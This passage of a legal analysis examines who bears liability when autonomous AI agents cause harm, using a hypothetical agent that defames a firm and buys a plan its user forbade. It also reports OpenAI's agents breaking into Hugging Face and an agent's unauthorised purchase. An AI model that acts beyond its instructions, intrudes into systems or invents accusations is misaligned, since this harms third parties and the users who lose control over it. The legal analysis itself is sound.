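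AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue or make anyone liable without fault. The claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains. The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, so the law mostly guards against future uses of that defense.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would use the bill to exclude any evidence about how an AI behaved. The California Legislature later added a provision allowing defendants to still present other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault.

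So the designer may not deny responsibility on the grounds that the agent wrote the post, but may argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent looking for clients to accuse a firm of not paying people. These arguments overlap, because an agent's independence is often the reason its behaviour was hard to foresee. A judge will have to let the jury hear how the agent came to write the post without letting the designer use the agent's independence as a complete excuse.

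In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, including fees, over wrong advice from its chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, to book at full fare and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required an application before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal rejected this.

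The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently given Moffatt wrong information. The result is sensible but has limited value as a precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and doesn't bind other courts. The facts were also easier than the designer's, since Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares, whereas the designer's agent made an unexpected claim about a stranger. Some businesses accept such losses without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honoured the incorrect prices the company's AI software had quoted to customers.

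Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, made a similar point in a speech on 25 September 2026. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, takes this as the administration's clearest statement so far on liability for autonomous agents. But the remark doesn't quite cover the false post, because the designer never told the agent to accuse anyone. The speech also isn't a rule, and private parties can't sue under the FTC Act.

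Ferguson has been more reluctant to blame providers for what their customers do. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's order penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency cancelled the order the next year. The FTC has now reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' security incidents. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the companies, not their customers, were running those agents.

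### Offences that require human intent

Harm that entitles a victim to damages may not be a crime. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that autonomous systems raise difficult questions under criminal laws that depend on human intent (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Ohm's example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Ohm said the published reports would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But no human at OpenAI told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that under Justice Department policy, prosecutors using the CFAA must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the department,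 would not bring a CFAA charge under current law.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, disagrees. He argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this, and that later companies act knowingly. This is a strong argument that a company was careless, but a weaker one that it committed a crime, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that one is doing so now. One CFAA offence, discussed in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), requires only recklessness about the damage, but the unauthorised access must still be intentional.

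Libel law has a similar gap. If the firm were famous enough to count as a public figure, it would have to prove the designer knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The designer never read the post, so the firm would probably lose, even if the designer had been very careless. A human employee who invented the same story would have known it was false.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both would face criminal and civil liability. The "should have known" test would make developers easier to prosecute than operators. Because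 the bill deals with hacking, it wouldn't help a firm that an agent has defamed.

### Claims against the provider

The firm's lawyer would at least consider suing the provider because it has more money than the designer. *Product liability* looks attractive because the claimant may not have to prove carelessness. The claimant generally has to show that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused harm during foreseeable use. The defect can be a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning.

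American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot app after her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the app's design proceed. The parties settled before a final ruling. Even if the designer's agent is a product, product liability claims normally cover only injuries and damage to other property, so they don't cover the firm's lost contract or the designer's unwanted plan.

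The proposed AI LEAD Act would settle the first question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Under the introduced text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, a claimant suing over a design would still have to prove that the developer failed to use reasonable care.

The firm could also sue the provider for libel, but the early cases are mixed. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The same year, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

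The designer's case falls between these two. People who read the post on social media never saw the provider's warnings, so OpenAI's best argument is weaker here. But the provider can say that the post came from a customer's account, whereas xAI's chatbot posted from xAI's own account, and that the provider never adopted the statement.

To prove the provider negligent, the firm would need to identify a reasonable safeguard that would have stopped the post, such as making the agent wait for approval before publishing an accusation about a named business. The provider would answer that software can't reliably recognise every accusation and that customers dislike interruptions. The firm could reply, with good reason, that the check only needed to catch a sentence that named a firm and said it doesn't pay people.

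The designer has a separate claim against the provider over the unwanted plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) notes that an OpenAI agent made an early unauthorised purchase because a safeguard failed, and that the same failure might have allowed much larger mistakes. A provider that sells purchasing agents after incidents like this would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee an unwanted purchase, but its disclaimers could still defeat the claim.

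*Consumer protection law* may help if the provider advertised that its agent never spends money without approval. The FTC could treat that claim as deceptive. The designer could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law after losing money, but that law mainly lets people recover what they paid to the defendant, and the $480 went to the code host. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages but covers only things bought for personal, family or household use. It doesn't apply here because the designer bought the agent to find clients.

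### Claims against the service

In the United States, the social media service is almost fully protected from the firm's libel claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information from someone else. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that this protection continues even after a service learns that a post may be libellous. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the same court refused to let a libel judgment against a reviewer force Yelp to remove the reviews.

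Section 230 should still protect a social media company when an agent writes a post, because the information came from someone other than the company. That could change if the company also supplied the agent, because it would then have helped to create the post, and Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own content. A separate company that supplied the agent would have trouble using Section 230 for the same reason.

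The firm is in a stronger position under European law, because the EU's Digital Services Act says a host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and doesn't act promptly. A German firm could therefore report the post on the first day and, if the service left it up for a month, claim that the service was partly responsible for the harm that followed the report.

The code host is in a different position because it has the designer's money. The designer may want a refund even if the host did nothing wrong, and whether the host owes one depends on the contract rules for mistakes and authority.

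### The EU's new rules on defective products

EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on sale after that date and replaces rules from 1985. Software counts as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. According to the directive's preamble, a provider that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains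 responsible for harm from that behaviour. A company cannot exclude this liability by contract.

The directive covers only a narrow range of damage, however. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. A family may therefore have a claim against the provider if an agent deletes their photographs, but a freelancer whose client files are deleted can't claim under it.

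It also wouldn't help with either loss in the designer's case, even if everyone involved were in Germany. The firm isn't an individual, and the lost contract and the $480 plan are both purely financial losses.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and completed the withdrawal that October.

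The firm would therefore have to rely on national law. Germany's Civil Code makes a person liable for spreading a false statement that endangers someone's credit or livelihood if the person should have known it was false. This rule fits the accusation about unpaid freelancers well, but the firm would still have to argue about how carefully the designer should have supervised the agent. The withdrawn proposal might have made it easier to prove that the designer's carelessness caused the harm, but the firm would still have had to prove that the designer was careless.

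### Terms that move the loss to the user

Companies can use contracts to decide some of these questions in advance. In its original rules, Moltbook described agents as responsible for what they posted and asked humans to monitor them. Under the March 2026 terms, users agree that they are "solely responsible" for their agents' "actions or omissions", as Shapiro (2026) reports in *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

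This clause can bind a user who accepted the terms. If an agent's post led to a lawsuit, that user would have trouble recovering the cost from Meta, which owns Moltbook. The clause cannot take away the rights of the person the agent defamed, because that person never agreed to it. In the United States, Section 230, a federal law, would protect Meta from most such claims regardless of Moltbook's terms.

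Since 22 March 2026, the American retailer Target has treated any order by its AI shopping assistant as authorised by the customer, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). Target also says it doesn't guarantee that the agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". Customers can still return the agent's purchases under Target's ordinary returns policy.

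Target's rule is fairly mild for a lamp in the wrong colour because the return policy lets the buyer send it back. A similar clause in the code host's terms would be harsher, because the designer can't return a year of hosting. The clause would probably bind the designer unless the host hid it or a court found it grossly unfair.

A shop's terms also don't bind the customer's bank, which has to apply federal law rather than the shop's definition of "authorised". That law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but it may not protect the designer. It defines unauthorised use as use by another *person* without authority, and an agent is not a person. The bank could also argue that the designer gave the agent access to a browser with a saved card.

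Providers often also require customers to *indemnify* them, or repay them for claims that arise from the customer's use. If the firm won $30,000 from the provider, the provider could try to recover that sum from the designer, but it would bear the loss itself if the designer had no savings. An indemnity can therefore change who ultimately pays without reducing what the firm may claim. California also refuses to enforce terms that excuse a company's own fraud or deliberate harm.

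In *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, Kim expects adhesive terms to be the most common way of regulating AI in the near future, before courts and legislators catch up. If a user is harmed, Kim would let the company enforce terms that assert its property rights, such as rules about how people may use its software. If someone else is harmed, Kim would hold the company strictly liable. This distinction is sensible because the designer could at least have read the provider's terms, while the firm had no opportunity to reject them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* lists a section on "unconscionable liability limitations", which addresses the same problem.

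### Proposals for dividing the loss

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that act on their own. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fill this gap.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), would apply objective standards of conduct to people who design, deploy or use an AI. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so people could escape laws that depend on intent by using software to do the work. Objective standards would require these people to take reasonable care, or presume that they intended the foreseeable results. In some areas, Ayres and Balkin would accept strict liability. They see no reason why replacing a human helper with an AI should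 reduce a person's duty of care.

For the false post, their approach gives much the same answer as California's negligence rule. It would matter more if the firm were a public figure, because a court could examine how the designer supervised the agent instead of looking for someone who knew the post was false, when nobody did. But to protect free speech, the Supreme Court requires proof of that knowledge or of serious doubt about the post's truth, so legislators couldn't simply replace the test with a reasonable-care standard.

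Other proposals would place more responsibility on providers. A provider can add a safeguard once for all its customers, while the designer can supervise only one agent. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The objection is that a provider may know very little about what a customer wants. It couldn't tell from the words alone whether a customer's complaint about unpaid work was true. This is a good defence to a claim over the false post, but it is weak for the paid plan because the agent ignored a clear instruction.

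Under *strict liability*, a company would have to pay for harm its agents cause, even without proof that it was careless. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that this would shift risk from society to the companies seeking revenue. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers and their agents cause 100 losses of $30,000 a year. Strict liability would add $30 to the annual cost of serving each customer. Under a negligence rule, the strangers harmed would bear any part of that $3 million that didn't result from someone's carelessness.

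Critics usually object that operators will take less care if the provider always pays. Having operators indemnify the provider could partly restore their incentive, at least for those who have money. The constitutional objection is harder to answer. *Gertz* forbids liability without fault for defaming a private person, at least on matters of public concern, so Congress might be able to impose strict liability for a deleted disk but not for a false post. Ohm's proposal avoids this problem because it covers only serious injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, but it would not cover either of the designer's losses.

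*Compulsory insurance* is meant to cover harm when whoever is liable can't pay. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed requiring it for operators of high-risk AI, alongside strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. Insurers might also encourage precautions by charging less for agents that ask for approval before publishing or buying anything. But they have little data for setting prices. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, has also offered wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

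Insurance also needs a liability rule. If the law requires negligence and the designer wasn't negligent, a liability insurer owes the firm nothing. A liability policy wouldn't normally cover the designer's own $480 loss either, because it pays for harm to other people.

| Approach | Who bears the $30,000 from the false post | Who bears the $480 for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Present California law | The designer if negligent, perhaps with the provider; otherwise the firm | Usually the designer, unless the host gives a refund or the provider is liable |
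| Objective standard of care | Much the same, but a famous firm would have a better chance if the Constitution allowed it | The provider if it designed the agent carelessly; otherwise the designer |
| More responsibility for providers | The provider if a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the post | The provider, because the agent ignored a clear ban |
| Strict liability for harm to third parties | The provider, if the Constitution allows it for libel | Still depends on the contract, because the designer is a user |
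| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer, but only if the designer or provider is liable | The designer, unless the provider is liable |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Not covered | Not covered |

The choice of rule matters most if the designer took sensible precautions and the agent still published the post. A negligence rule leaves the firm with the loss, while strict liability moves it to a company that can spread the cost over all its customers. If the designer was plainly careless, the firm can sue under either rule, but it can recover its full loss only if the designer has $30,000.
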